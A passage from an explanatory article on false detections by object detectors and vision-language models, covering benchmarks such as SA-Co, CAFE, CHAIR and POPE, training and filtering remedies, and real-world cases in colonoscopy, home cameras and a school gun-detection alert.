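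SAM 3's lead is large, but the comparison favours it in two ways. Its training data came from the same process as the test data, including the procedure for choosing absent phrases. Carion and colleagues also set the thresholds of Grounding DINO, LLMDet and OWLv2 on another dataset, LVIS, and used them unchanged on this test. But phrases that had fooled earlier versions of SAM 3 may be harder for SAM 3 than for its rivals.

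They also trained smaller or shorter versions of SAM 3 to see what each component adds. The two experiments used different set-ups, so the first two rows can't be compared with the other four.

| Version | MCC | Outline score | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No presence score | 0.77 | 65.4 | 50.7 |
| Presence score | 0.82 | 63.4 | 52.2 |
| No hard negatives | 0.44 | 62.4 | 28.3 |
| 5 hard negatives per picture | 0.62 | 62.9 | 39.4 |
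| 15 hard negatives per picture | 0.67 | 62.4 | 41.8 |
| 30 hard negatives per picture | 0.68 | 62.8 | 43.0 |

The outline score covers only pictures that contain the concept, and the combined score multiplies it by the MCC. Hard negatives raised the MCC by 0.24, with three quarters of that gain coming from the first five per picture, but they hardly changed the outline score. Without them, the detector could already find things about as well, but it was poor at returning nothing when the concept was absent. The presence score raised the MCC by only 0.05 and lowered the outline score by two points, so the choice of training examples seems to matter much more than the presence score.

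### A suitcase with a giraffe's coat

*From Pixels to Concepts* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents CAFE, a benchmark that tests models with phrases that fit one cue in a picture but not the object. Each of its 2,146 edited pictures has a correct phrase and a misleading one. In 1,111 pictures, the object has a new surface, as with a suitcase in a giraffe's pattern, for which the misleading phrase is "giraffe". In 593, the object is in new surroundings, as with a teddy bear in snow, for which the misleading phrase is "polar bear". In the other 442, the object keeps its outline but is made of another material, as with an airplane made of cloud.

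Liang and colleagues found that SAM 3 and other models often accurately outlined an object that the prompt misnamed. SAM 3 identified a teddy bear as a polar bear with high confidence. One would expect these errors if texture, scene or shape alone could lead a model to detect an object that isn't there.

The test doesn't measure how much each edit contributes, because each sample tries the misleading phrase only on the edited picture. SAM 3 might also accept a teddy bear as a polar bear in a bedroom. Some of the phrases are debatable too. The misleading phrase is "real airplane" for an airplane made of cloud and "living dove" for a dove made of crystal. A model that ignored the adjectives would fail, but many people would call a crystal dove a dove. Every picture also contains a clearly outlined target, so CAFE doesn't test bare gravel or rock. The cloud airplane comes closest, since it is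 a material that happens to have the shape of an object.

### Broader training and the choice of words

Broad training seems to help detectors with unfamiliar pictures. SAM 3's AP was 56.4 on COCO and 55.7 on COCO-O, which contains COCO's classes in sketches, cartoons, paintings and other unusual forms. But broad training alone doesn't guarantee this, since Grounding DINO-T's AP fell from 45.7 on COCO to 35.3 on COCO-O.

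*Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?* (2025) describes a test with computer-generated objects on roads. Faster R-CNN scored less than 2.5% on a measure that combines precision and recall, far below all the detectors that take text prompts. The task was to find unexpected objects, which puts a detector with a fixed list of object types at a disadvantage to one that accepts a general phrase. The text-prompted detectors' scores also changed with the prompt, even between general phrases with similar meanings.

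Wu, Liu and Zhen (2026), in *SAM 3 Sees More Than It Detects*, measured how much wording affects SAM 3's detections. On a set of photographs that all show transparent objects, SAM 3 returned a detection for "glass" in 93% of the pictures and for "see-through object" in 1%. The part of SAM 3 that marks the pixels matching a phrase found the right area almost equally well for both, with IoUs of 0.88 and 0.84. The presence score had blocked the detections for "see-through object". Wu and colleagues compared 18 pairs of a plain noun and a descriptive phrase, and in every pair SAM 3 returned detections more often for the noun. Results for a later version, SAM 3.1, were almost identical across their tests.

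On photographs of camouflaged animals, SAM 3 accepted the phrase "camouflaged object" in only 2% of the pictures. These errors were misses, but they bear on false detections because the same presence score controls both. When Wu and colleagues fixed that score at 1, the IoU of the model's detections rose from 0.01 to 0.47, but this setting removes the detector's main means of rejecting an absent concept. Trying several phrases until one produces a detection also reduces misses at the risk of more false detections, since each new phrase is another opportunity for the detector to mistake a boulder for an object that isn't there.

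Wu and colleagues trained a separate presence score for UNVEIL, their extension of SAM 3. The negative examples for the phrase "camouflaged object" include photographs that show only background, which are rare in COCO. UNVEIL can still mistake a dark surface for a shadow. In the paper's opening example, its outline for "shadow" also covers a dark sofa.

SAM 3 also seems worse at rejecting absent concepts in specialised pictures. *Eye image segmentation using visual and concept prompts with Segment Anything Model* (2026) compares it with SAM 2, which takes visual prompts such as clicks instead of text. With text prompts, SAM 3 had a lower false-alarm rate than SAM 2 only for the pupil, and in only one of four datasets. For the iris and the white of the eye, its rate was higher in all four. The comparison is uneven because a visual prompt marks exactly what SAM 2 should follow, but it shows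 that a good score on SA-Co/Gold may not carry over to close-up pictures of eyes.

Text-prompted detectors can benefit from broader training and still be sensitive to wording. A detector trained on many materials has more ways to recognise rock as rock, and one trained on phrases confirmed to be absent from an image learns to return nothing. A user with one fixed target may get most of that benefit from a phrase tested on local scenery. The risk of these errors is greater for a user who types a new phrase every time. In COCO-FP, the closest comparison between the two types, text-prompted detectors lost about as many points as fixed-list detectors, but that comparison predates SAM 3.

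### Models that answer in words

Vision-language models can make the same kind of error in text, by mentioning an object that isn't in the picture. They write a description one word or part of a word at a time, and each choice depends on the picture and on the words already written, so those words become a second kind of context. After "a table with plates and glasses", a fork is a likely continuation whether or not the picture shows one.

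Researchers measure such errors with CHAIR, which Rohrbach and colleagues introduced in 2018. A program picks out the objects in each description and compares them with COCO's annotations. It reports two figures:

CHAIRi = absent objects mentioned / all objects mentioned

CHAIRs = descriptions that mention an absent object / all descriptions

In tests by Ren, Gao and colleagues on 500 COCO pictures, 13.8% of the objects LLaVA-1.5-7B mentioned were absent from the picture (CHAIRi), and 49.4% of its descriptions mentioned at least one absent object (CHAIRs). The second figure is much higher because a description names several objects. If each had a 13.8% chance of being absent, independently of the others, a description with five objects would have a 52% chance of containing at least one error. CHAIRs therefore tends to rise with the length of the description. LLaVA-1.5 dates from 2023, so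 these measurements, though made in 2026, are a poor guide to the best current models.

*HaloProbe* (Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues, 2026) examined the same model's descriptions of 5,000 COCO pictures. The model tended to mention false objects late in a description and usually only once, while it mentioned real objects more often. This fits the idea that the earlier words in a description influence what the model writes next.

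When Zohrabi and colleagues compared words at the same position in a description, the model often gave the picture as much attention when it invented an object as when it named a real one, or more. Attention means the weight that the network gives to each part of its input when it chooses the next word. On average, the model gave the picture more attention when it named real objects, but attention to the picture falls as a description goes on, and false objects come late.

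Song, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Segmentation-Based Attention Entropy*, examined where the model's attention went as it described a picture. When it named a real object, attention concentrated on the matching region, such as the dog when the model wrote "dog". When it named an object that wasn't there, attention spread over several unrelated regions. This suggests that the picture itself can contribute to the error. The comparison needs the same caution, since attention might spread out late in a description even for real objects.

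CHAIR also misses objects outside its vocabulary, and a correction can shift errors to words it doesn't count. *CLOSE* (2026) reports a test in which Qwen3-VL-8B, a more recent model, described 500 pictures. Another AI model, which didn't know the method under test, found that the descriptions mentioned 312 objects that weren't in the pictures, 153 of them outside the official vocabulary. A check limited to the official vocabulary removed the other 159, but Qwen3-VL-8B replaced some of them with words the check didn't cover, and the 153 grew to 210. The official count fell to zero, but the total fell by only a third. A check with a wider vocabulary left 9 false objects but also removed 24% of the real ones.

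POPE, which Li and colleagues introduced in 2023, avoids the difficulty of picking objects out of a description. It asks yes-or-no questions, such as whether there is a fork in the picture. Its three versions differ in how they choose the absent objects:

| Version | Choice of absent objects | Possible question about a picture of a laid table |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Any class that is absent | Is there a surfboard? |
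| Popular | Absent classes that are most common in the dataset | Is there a car? |
| Adversarial | Absent classes that most often appear with the objects present | Is there a fork? |

Wrong answers to the random questions show how readily a model answers yes in general. If it makes more mistakes on the popular questions, it is probably biased towards common objects. A further increase on the adversarial questions suggests that the other objects in the picture influence its answers. These last two effects overlap, because people and chairs are common and also appear beside many other objects. Missing labels may also exaggerate the effect of context. An unlabelled fork is much more likely on a laid table than an unlabelled surfboard, so some answers marked wrong on the adversarial questions may be right.

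Ren, Gao and colleagues used an open-vocabulary detector to check LLaVA-1.5-7B's answers. They searched for each object with four wordings, such as "fork" and "a photo of fork", and gave a detection more weight if all four found the object in the same place. Accuracy rose by 1.8 percentage points on popular questions and 3.2 on adversarial ones. The larger gain on adversarial questions fits the idea that familiar combinations of objects had misled the model, though there may also have been more mistakes to correct. The same check reduced CHAIRs from 49.4% to 32.8%.

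A detector can also make a language model's mistake worse. Song and colleagues describe a four-legged robot whose vision-language model names a target in the scene. YOLO-World then searches for that target and returns a box, and the robot plans a path to it. If the model names a chair that isn't there, the detector's best match may be a patch of wall. Unless the detector can return no box, the robot would then have a location for a chair that doesn't exist.

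## What reduces these errors, and at what cost?

Raising a detector's confidence threshold removes false boxes, but the detector then misses more real objects. Better training or an extra check is worth the effort only if it removes as many false boxes with fewer missed objects.

### Raising the threshold

Suppose a camera takes 10,000 photographs of a hillside, and 500 sheep appear in them. With invented numbers, the results at four thresholds might be:

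| Threshold | False boxes | Sheep found | Sheep missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 400 | 460 | 40 |
| 0.5 | 150 | 430 | 70 |
| 0.7 | 60 | 375 | 125 |
| 0.9 | 20 | 240 | 260 |

Raising the threshold from 0.3 to 0.5 removes 250 false boxes but misses 30 more sheep, or about eight false boxes removed for each sheep missed. Raising it to 0.7 removes another 90 false boxes and misses another 55 sheep. Raising it to 0.9 removes only 40 more false boxes and misses another 135 sheep.

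The best threshold depends on how much a missed sheep matters. If missing one is as bad as five false alarms, the weighted error total at 0.5 is 150 + 5 × 70 = 500, lower than at 0.3 (600) or 0.7 (685). If sheep were ten times rarer but the hillside produced the same false boxes, the total would fall to 150 + 5 × 7 = 185 at 0.5 and 60 + 5 × 12.5 = 122.5 at 0.7, making 0.7 the better threshold. A threshold chosen on photographs full of sheep is therefore likely to be too low for a hillside where sheep are rare.

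When a detector scores a boulder higher than most real sheep, no threshold will help much, so the developer has to change the scores or use other information.

### Training on photographs without the object

Developers can add photographs without any target object to the training set. Every candidate in them counts as background, so the detector gets examples of surfaces that its labelled photographs lack. (In Faster R-CNN, the second stage uses these examples only if the developer lowers Girshick's overlap limit to zero.)

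Training on most object-free photographs improves a detector little, because it already detects nothing in them. If it draws a false box on one hillside photograph in 200, then 2,000 random hillside photographs contain only about ten useful mistakes. Developers can collect more through hard-negative mining, in which they run the trained detector on a large set of object-free photographs, keep those in which it detects something, and train it further on them. The new weights may produce new mistakes, so developers usually repeat the procedure.

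An online version does this during training. At each step, the program computes the loss for all candidates and adjusts the weights using only the candidates with the highest loss. The focal loss has a similar effect without a sharp cut-off. Both methods use only candidates from the training photographs, so neither replaces a search for new ones.

Hard negatives can also make a detector miss objects. Suppose a detector can't tell distant sheep from a certain kind of boulder, and its training photographs contain 100 of these sheep and 50 of these boulders. The ordinary training loss is lowest when the detector gives them all a score of 100/150 = 0.67. If the developer adds 200 more boulders, the best score drops to 100/350 = 0.29. With a threshold of 0.5, the detector stops reporting the boulders as sheep, but it also misses all the distant sheep. It can reject the boulders without missing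 the sheep only if it can learn a difference between them.

### Photographs of near misses

He, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in YOLO-based Object Detection Models*, used photographs of objects that resemble the target classes but don't belong to them. They started with YOLOv10 detectors trained on Pascal VOC or on BDD100k's driving scenes. A language model suggested categories from Caltech 256, a collection of photographs sorted by object, and people checked the suggestions. Another detector, trained on more than 500 classes, then helped remove any photograph that showed a target object.

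About 2,000 photographs remained. He and colleagues trained the detectors for another 20 passes through the original data plus these photographs, treating everything in the added photographs as background. They then tested the detectors on two sets of about 1,000 Open Images photographs without target objects. The "near" set shows objects similar to the target classes, while the "far" set shows less similar objects and backgrounds without recognisable objects. None of the test categories appeared in the additional training.

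They later repeated the experiment with Faster R-CNN and RT-DETR. These are the numbers of false boxes for the detectors trained on driving scenes:

| Detector | Near, before | Near, after | Far, before | Far, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv10 | 701 | 133 | 666 | 85 |
| Faster R-CNN | 2,576 | 394 | 1,634 | 242 |
| RT-DETR | 3,145 | 967 | 1,220 | 426 |

The reductions ranged from 65% to 87%, except for some smaller ones in detectors trained on Pascal VOC. Faster R-CNN's false boxes on the near set fell by 44%, and RT-DETR's on the far set fell by 39%.

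YOLOv10's mAP on driving scenes fell by about one point, from roughly 26. The detector could still miss many more objects than before, because AP depends only on the order of the scores. If training lowered every score by a fifth, AP would not change, but a pedestrian who used to score 0.6 would score 0.48 and be missed at a threshold of 0.5. On the near set, the average score of YOLOv10's boxes fell from 0.46 to 0.29. A developer should check whether scores on real objects have fallen too, and choose a new threshold if they have.

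Photographs from categories less similar to the target classes also reduced the errors. In another experiment, He and colleagues used CLIP to rank the candidate categories by how similar their names were to the target classes. Before the additional training, the detector drew 770 false boxes on the near set and 574 on the far set. Training with the most similar categories reduced these to 143 and 60, and training with the least similar ones reduced them to 226 and 108. The most similar categories also lowered mAP more (by 1.7 points, compared with 1.1). Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from adding unfamiliar photographs of any kind.

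A few photographs can be enough to reduce these errors if the developer knows what causes them. One detector trained on driving scenes often labelled horses as pedestrians. Using 64 horse photographs as background examples cut its false boxes on other horse photographs by more than 60%, and using 200 cut them by more than 80%. Adding more helped little. A similar number might be enough for one kind of gravel, though gravel in changing light and weather may need more.

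These experiments provide less evidence about bare surfaces, because He and colleagues don't count the object-free pictures in the far set separately. In one relevant example, the VOC detector reported many birds in green scenes full of trees, and maps of the network's activity were brightest on the vegetation. After the additional training, the activity on ordinary photographs was more concentrated on the objects. He and colleagues suggest that the detector had learned that the surroundings alone are not enough evidence. Their maps show where the network's features are strong, but not which pixels raised the score for "bird".

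### Giving unknown objects a class

A detector can also learn to report unfamiliar objects as unknown, which matters for a car that must avoid whatever is on the road. *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure* (Ilyas, Mütze and colleagues, 2026) presents one way to do this, called SynOE-OD. ChatGPT listed objects that would be unusual in a street, and Stable Diffusion, an image generator, painted them into street photographs, either on empty road or in place of a labelled object. Grounding DINO then found the exact position of each painted object, and the detector learned "unknown" as one more class.

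They compared a detector trained this way with one trained only on ordinary street scenes. To make the comparison possible, they counted every box from the ordinary detector as "unknown", whatever its label.

| Test set | Unknown objects | Ordinary detector: found | Ordinary detector: false boxes | SynOE-OD: found | SynOE-OD: false boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoadObstacle | 557 | 142 | 144 | 474 | 471 |
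| RoadAnomaly | 731 | 445 | 6,772 | 419 | 1,222 |
| LostAndFound | 1,928 | 553 | 3,932 | 1,245 | 2,565 |

SynOE-OD found far more of the unknown objects in two of the three sets. But because of the relabelling, the results don't show whether it also stops labelling them as cars or pedestrians, which is the error that matters here. The ordinary detector's "false boxes" may also include correct detections of real cars, since the test covers only unknown objects. The new class also introduces errors. On RoadObstacle, about half of SynOE-OD's boxes were false, and some may lie on bare road.

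The new class also lowered the detector's accuracy on the seven known classes, from a mean AP of 40.8 to 38.8, with the largest losses for bicycles (3.5 points) and trailers (3.2). Both are rare in the training photographs, and the generator had painted over some of them. Buses are also rare, but the generator painted over none of them, and their AP fell by only 0.7 points. Using a quarter of the altered pictures gave most of the benefit, and AP for known classes fell only from 40.4 to 40.0.

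### Putting objects in new scenes

Zlotnikov and colleagues, who found that detectors miss many objects in unusual scenes, also tried to make detectors depend less on context. They retrained eight versions of a medium-sized YOLO26 on COCO's training photographs plus about 11,000 altered ones. Each version used one kind of alteration, such as moving objects to new scenes, rotating them or replacing the background with noise. They compared these versions with a ninth trained on COCO alone.

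On 990 unaltered photographs, the versions trained on altered pictures reached an AP of 88.8 to 90.4 at an IoU of 0.5, up from 87.7. They missed 0.096 to 0.112 objects per photograph, down from 0.123. These two results count as one piece of evidence, because AP (on a scale from 0 to 1) and misses per photograph add up to exactly 1 for every version. The versions trained on altered pictures also drew 22% to 36% more boxes.

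Zlotnikov and colleagues don't report how many of the additional boxes were false, and the number is hard to work out from their other figures. COCO photographs have 7.4 labelled objects on average, so if the figure of 0.123 misses per photograph covered all of them, YOLO26 would have found more than 98%, which is implausibly good. The figure probably covers one chosen object in each photograph, in which case the additional boxes could be correct detections of other objects, false detections or a mixture. If it did cover every labelled object, nearly all the additional boxes would have to be false, duplicates or on unlabelled objects, because so few labelled objects were left to find.

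The retraining did little to make the detector independent of the scene. On objects moved to new scenes, the robustness score (where 1 means no loss of AP) rose from 0.346 to 0.385 in the version trained on such pictures. On the four tests of alterations it had not trained on, that version averaged 0.880 and the comparison version 0.872, a gain of less than one point. Zlotnikov and colleagues report a gain of 11.3 points because they averaged the comparison version's score over five tests, including the new scenes, on which every version did badly.

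The altered pictures all contain objects, so they mainly teach a detector to find objects in unusual places, such as a sheep in a car park. To reduce false detections of sheep on empty hillsides, a developer could try erasing the sheep from hillside photographs and using the results as background examples. The developer would have to make sure that the detector doesn't just learn to recognise traces left by the erasing program.

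### Checking each box

Some checks leave the detector's weights unchanged and decide afterwards which boxes to keep. He and colleagues tried discarding a Faster R-CNN box if its background score, which the detector normally ignores at this stage, was higher than the score of every object class. Their precision and recall figures imply these counts for every 1,000 labelled objects:

| Training set | Rule | Objects found | False boxes |
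|---|---|---|---|
| Pascal VOC | off | 697 | 583 |
| Pascal VOC | on | 646 | 284 |
| BDD100k | off | 716 | 452 |
| BDD100k | on | 639 | 200 |

The rule removed about six false boxes for each object lost on VOC, and about three on BDD100k. A developer should compare this with how many false boxes are removed by raising the threshold until the detector loses the same number of objects. Many of the discarded boxes were on small, partly hidden or badly lit objects, and most counted as false because their IoU was low. Some of the improvement may therefore come from removing badly placed boxes on real objects rather than boxes on background.

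Out-of-distribution scores use more information than the detector's final scores. One method, k-nearest neighbours (KNN), compares the features in a new box with those of boxes from ordinary photographs. If even the closest matches are very different, the program flags the box as unfamiliar. He and colleagues added such a filter to YOLOv10. Without the near-miss training, the filter reduced false boxes from 701 to 363 on the near set and from 666 to 371 on the far set. With that training, it reduced them from 133 to 80 on the near set and from 85 to 47 on the far set. The filter took 0.3 milliseconds, so speed is not an obstacle.

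A filter of this kind also rejects real objects. At the usual 95% setting, a detector that finds 800 of 1,000 sheep would lose about 40 of those 800. The counts of 80 and 47 match a setting that He and colleagues chose after leaving out unusual-looking members of the known classes, such as birds with rare shapes or colours. If they had included these, the filter would have left 93 and 57 false boxes. The stricter setting used in the experiment rejects more than 5% of the ordinary boxes, and the unusual birds are the most likely to be rejected.

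Such filters can also reject some objects more often than others because of their size or position in the picture. Features from small boxes differ from those of large boxes, and objects cut off by the picture's edge differ again, so a single limit may reject many small sheep and hardly any large ones. Lee, Park and Kang (2026), in *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection*, address this with a test called PLUM, which sorts boxes into eight groups by size and by whether they touch the edge, and compares each new box only with its own group.

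PLUM measures how far the features in the box lie from the average for each known class and converts the smallest distance into a score, so that a better fit scores higher. After a correction for size within the group, it ranks the score:

rank = (1 + reference boxes that score no higher) / (1 + all reference boxes in the group)

With 999 reference boxes, a new box that fits worse than all but one of them gets a rank of 2/1,000 = 0.002. A giraffe that Faster R-CNN had labelled a horse with 0.96 confidence got this rank, while a real horse got a rank of 0.92. If the program rejects every box with a rank below 0.05, it should reject at most about 5% of the correct detections in each group.

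Lee and colleagues illustrate the benefit of separate limits for small and large boxes with an example containing equal numbers of each. Distances for known objects are centred on 10 in small boxes and 0 in large ones. Distances for unknown objects are centred 2 units higher in each group, and the standard deviation is always 1. A single limit that accepts 95% of known objects overall rejects 10% of the small ones and none of the large ones. It catches 76% of small unknown objects and no large ones, which is 38% of all unknown objects. In each group, separate limits reject 5% of known objects and catch 64% of unknown ones.

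On the standard benchmark, PLUM scored a known object higher than an unknown one in 91.5% to 97.5% of pairs, depending on the datasets. The benchmark tests objects that the detector wasn't trained to recognise, not background. PLUM may also catch a woolly-looking boulder mistaken for a sheep, if the boulder's features lie far from those of real sheep. It is weaker on familiar background, because its reference boxes are the detector's own detections on training photographs, whether right or wrong. If the detector often reported a kerb as a car in those photographs, PLUM would score the kerb as normal. The 5% limit also depends on the reference boxes resembling those the detector will draw in use, which they may not if the camera is in a new place.

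A second model can also check the boxes. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Objects through Class-Conditioned Inpainting* proposes using an image generator, such as Stable Diffusion, to look for inconsistencies with the detector's label, because a generator learns differently from a detector and may not share its mistakes. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a detector draws 800 correct boxes and 200 false ones, and a second model accepts 95% of the correct boxes and 20% of the false ones. The system would keep 760 correct boxes and 40 false ones. But if both models had learned from the same photographs, the second might accept 60% of the false boxes, leaving 120. A developer therefore has to test the second model on the detector's actual mistakes, because its general accuracy doesn't show how many of them it would catch.

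### Checking over time and place

A camera that takes many pictures of the same scene offers more evidence than a single photograph. The system could raise an alarm only if the detector draws a box in roughly the same place in at least three of five consecutive images. In this invented example, each image is independent of the others:

| In front of the camera | Chance of a box in one image | Chance of an alarm |
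|---|---|---|
| Flickering reflection | 2% | 0.008% |
| Real sheep | 70% | 84% |
| Woolly-looking boulder | 90% | 99% |

The rule almost eliminates alarms from the reflection, but the boulder passes it more easily than the sheep does. Requiring agreement between images helps against intermittent errors, but a bare surface in steady light tends to produce the same error in every image. The rule also delays each alarm and misses a sheep that is in view for only two images.

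On a fixed camera, if the detector draws nearly the same box around the boulder for hours, the system can stop reporting that box. It should keep the location stored for more than a day, since the boulder's score may drop below the threshold at night and rise above it again in the morning. This method can also hide a sleeping sheep or a parked car, because they stay still too, and a sheep standing in front of the boulder, because it may get much the same box. The system can reduce these misses by reporting the box again when the pixels inside it change a lot.

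The method is least suitable for errors that the detector learned from the scene, such as the false vehicles in empty parking spaces that Qian and colleagues describe. Suppressing detections in one of those spaces would also hide many real vehicles. Training the detector further on pictures of the empty space is safer.

Cameras on drones and cars move, so a list of image locations that often cause errors won't work for them. Comparing several images is still possible, but a rock may look like a person from every angle the camera captures.

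### Which remedy for which error?

For bare surfaces, the most promising remedy is to train on object-free photographs from the place where the detector will work, including ones it got wrong. A hillside has a limited range of surfaces, which the developer can photograph in different seasons and weather. On a fixed camera, suppressing boxes that recur in the same place can remove the false detections that remain in a few spots. An "unknown" class suits this problem poorly, because a detector should report nothing on bare gravel.

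Near-miss training is useful for objects that the detector wasn't trained to recognise, because its benefits extended to categories that weren't in the additional photographs. Out-of-distribution scores can catch some of the remaining errors. A system that counts sheep can ignore a goat, but a detector in a car should report the goat as an unknown object.

Missing labels need to be corrected, especially before hard-negative mining, which concentrates them. Suppose 10,000 photographs labelled as empty contain 100 overlooked sheep. The detector finds 80 of them and also draws 200 boxes on bare ground. Mining would treat all 280 detections as background. About 1% of the photographs contain a sheep, but 29% of the mined examples (80 of 280) would train the detector to ignore sheep.

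In 1,852 Open Images photographs that should have contained no target objects, He and colleagues estimated that about 13% of the objects that detectors reported really belonged to the known classes. Such wrong labels can harm training. Ilyas and colleagues' image generator had sometimes replaced a car with another car, which the program then labelled "unknown". Correcting 1,307 of these labels raised AP for cars from 51.0 to 54.7. A detector with a longer list of classes can find many such errors automatically, but someone should still look at the mined boxes before using them for training.

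## What do these errors mean for systems in use?

A detector that rarely makes mistakes can still produce mostly false alarms if the event it is meant to detect is even rarer. The harm depends on what follows an alarm. A doctor can dismiss a false detection in a second, but a false alarm has led armed police to handcuff four teenagers, and a car may brake before anyone can check.

### The arithmetic of rare events

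Suppose a security camera takes one image per second, and the detector raises a false alarm on one image in 100,000. A year has 31,536,000 seconds, so the camera produces about 315 false alarms a year. If one real intruder appears during that year and the detector catches him, 1 alarm in 316 is true. In general,

share of true alarms = real events caught / (real events caught + false alarms)

With one real event a year, the share changes as follows:

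| False alarms per image | False alarms per year | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 3,154 | 0.03% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 315 | 0.3% |
| 1 in 1 million | 32 | 3% |
| 1 in 10 million | 3 | 24% |
| 1 in 31.5 million | 1 | 50% |

The share of alarms that are real also depends on how many intruders a site gets. If ten came in a year and the detector caught them all, then at the original false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, 10 of the year's 325 alarms would be real, or about 3%.

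A fixed camera is also likely to repeat the same error. At one image per second, 315 false images are five and a quarter minutes of video, so a shadow that looked enough like a person could produce the year's total in one evening. Merging repeated detections would reduce the number of alarms, but the shadow may return the next evening and set off another.

A guard who has checked 300 false alarms may look less carefully at the next alarm, and could then miss a real intruder whom the detector found.

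### Folds of bowel wall

During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for polyps, growths on the lining of the bowel that can turn into cancer. Detection software draws a box on the live video around anything that looks like a polyp. Some folds in the lining resemble polyps, so the software sometimes draws a box around a fold, mistaking a background surface for an object. Medical researchers have recorded how often this happens.

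In a randomised trial, *Automatic Quality Control System and Adenoma Detection Rates During Routine Colonoscopy* (2025), a system of this kind made 809 false detections in 623 procedures, or 1.3 per procedure. Folds and other features of the bowel wall caused 72.6% of them, and the contents of the bowel caused the rest. The researchers also graded the false detections by time:

| Time | False detections | Share |
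|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | 515 | 63.7% |
| Up to 1 second | 255 | 31.5% |
| 1 to 3 seconds | 36 | 4.4% |
| More than 3 seconds | 3 | 0.4% |

A box can't appear for 0 seconds, so these times presumably show how long each detection delayed the doctor. If so, all but the three longest delays added up to at most 363 seconds, or about 0.6 seconds per procedure.

*Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy for Detection of Colon Polyps* (2020) reports 52 false detections, an average of 0.35 per procedure. Faeces caused 29 of them, while folds caused only 10. Another nine were ulcers, a cyst and tumours beneath the lining. These nine counted as errors because they weren't polyps, but a doctor would probably want to see them. Like the sharks and coins in tests of ordinary detectors, they were real things outside the target class.

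Much higher counts of false detections have been reported for GI Genius, a widely studied colonoscopy aid. *A Review of the Technology, Training, and Assessment Methods* reports that it drew false boxes on less than 1% of video frames. Doctors dismissed over 95% of the false detections without spending extra time on them. About 1.6 per procedure did take up time, but they added less than 10 seconds, roughly 1% of the time the doctor spent withdrawing the instrument and inspecting the bowel.

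If those 1.6 were about 5% of the total, GI Genius made around 30 false detections per procedure, some 90 times the figure in the 2020 study. That doesn't make it 90 times worse, because studies define false positives differently. Hsieh, Tang and colleagues (2021), in *Computer-Aided Detection False Positives in Colonoscopy*, explain that a common definition counts every activation, however brief. Other studies count only boxes that stay on the screen for more than one or two seconds. If a hospital compares two aids by their published false-positive rates, most of the difference may come from the definitions used.

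Doctors make such mistakes too. In *Advanced computer-aided detection system exhibits no more false positives than experienced endoscopists*, Lei, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared the system with doctors on images from 116 patients with small polyps. The system made no more false detections than the doctors did. Because the comparison used images, it doesn't show how often the system would distract a doctor during a live procedure.

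False boxes do little harm in colonoscopy because the doctor is already looking at the right place and decides what to do next. Polyps are also common. A 2025 trial classed doctors as medium-level if they found adenomas, a type of polyp, in 25% to 35% of their patients. By contrast, a security camera might not record a real intruder all year. If it took one image per second and 1% of its images had false boxes, it would produce 864 of those images a day.

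### Fires and bears at home

Some home security cameras now send their owners a written description of what they see. Hindustan Times' *Are Those Brake Lights or a House on Fire?* (May 2026) collects some of the mistakes:

| Alert | What was there | Type of error |
|---|---|---|
| The neighbour's house is on fire | Red brake lights in the dark | Light effect |
| Tornado | A funnel-shaped reflection in a window | Light effect |
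| Someone at a glass door | The reflection of a girl inside the house | Light effect |
| Bear | A raccoon | Another object |
| Bear | A fluttering flag | Another object |
| Bear | A woman in brown clothes, sweeping | Another object |

These systems describe the picture in words rather than just returning boxes labeled from a fixed list of classes, so their mistakes are only indirect evidence about object detectors. But the cause is easier to identify than usual in the light-effect cases, because the owners could compare the alert with the video or with what was happening in the house.

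The camera that reported the burning house pointed out of a living-room window in Houston. Its owner said the false fire reports kept recurring, as one would expect from a fixed camera.

Hindustan Times gives no error rate, and anecdotes can't supply one. Wyze, the maker of the Houston camera, has more than 13 million users, though not all of them pay for descriptions. With that many users, striking examples will appear even if mistakes are rare on any one camera. If a million cameras each made one alarming mistake every ten years, owners would receive about 274 such alerts a day.

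### A crisp packet in Baltimore County

On 20 October 2025, a detection system at Kenwood High School in Maryland mistook a student's crisp packet for a gun. Police officers, some with guns drawn, handcuffed and searched him and three friends. The packet was an object of another class, so this wasn't a false detection on a bare surface. A spokesperson for Omnilert, which makes the system, said in The Banner's *Baltimore County school gun detection system mistook a bag of chips* that the lighting, the packet's colours and the way the student held it had made it look like a gun. The student, who saw the image, said it looked like a bag of chips.

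The four students sued in November 2026. IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun, Sending Armed Police* gives the order of events in their complaint:

1. Shortly before 7.04 pm, the system flagged the packet with a confidence of 90%.
2. Omnilert's monitoring staff looked at an image, approved the alert and forwarded it to school and police personnel.
3. Within two minutes, three school and police officials recognised the packet and cancelled the alert. The original recipients got an automatic notice.
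4. More than ten minutes later, the principal opened the original alert and sent a screenshot to a police officer who worked with the school. He forwarded it to the police.
5. At 7.21 pm, the police sent officers to the school.

No court has ruled on these allegations, and the accounts differ. CBS News' *Baltimore County students sue over AI system that mistook Doritos bag* says the alert was cancelled after the search. This is probably wrong, because Omnilert says that school staff cancelled it within about two minutes. According to WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police after AI system mistook chips*, the lawsuit claims that the principal overrode the cancellation. Maryland's inspector general for education instead concluded that the principal had received no training on the system, did not notice the cancellation, and wrote in her message that the object might not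 be a weapon, according to a second-hand account in UA.News' *US students sue over AI weapon alert triggered by chips*.

Two groups of people checked the image before the police arrived. The first group made the same mistake as the detector, and although the second caught it, the alert had already gone to people who could act on it, and the correction did not stop them. A human check is much less useful if the alert reaches everyone before the check is complete. According to UA.News, the inspector general recommended training staff twice a year and sending alerts to fewer people.

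The inspector general also found that 99% of the system's alerts in Baltimore County schools were false, according to The New Republic's *Cops Detained Teens at Gunpoint After AI Misidentified Bag of Chips*. Even a very accurate detector could produce that figure, because guns in schools are rare. The students' lawyer told WMAR-2 News that the county has 12 false positives a day. At that rate, there would be 4,380 a year, and about 99% of alerts would be false even if the system also found 40 real guns in that time.

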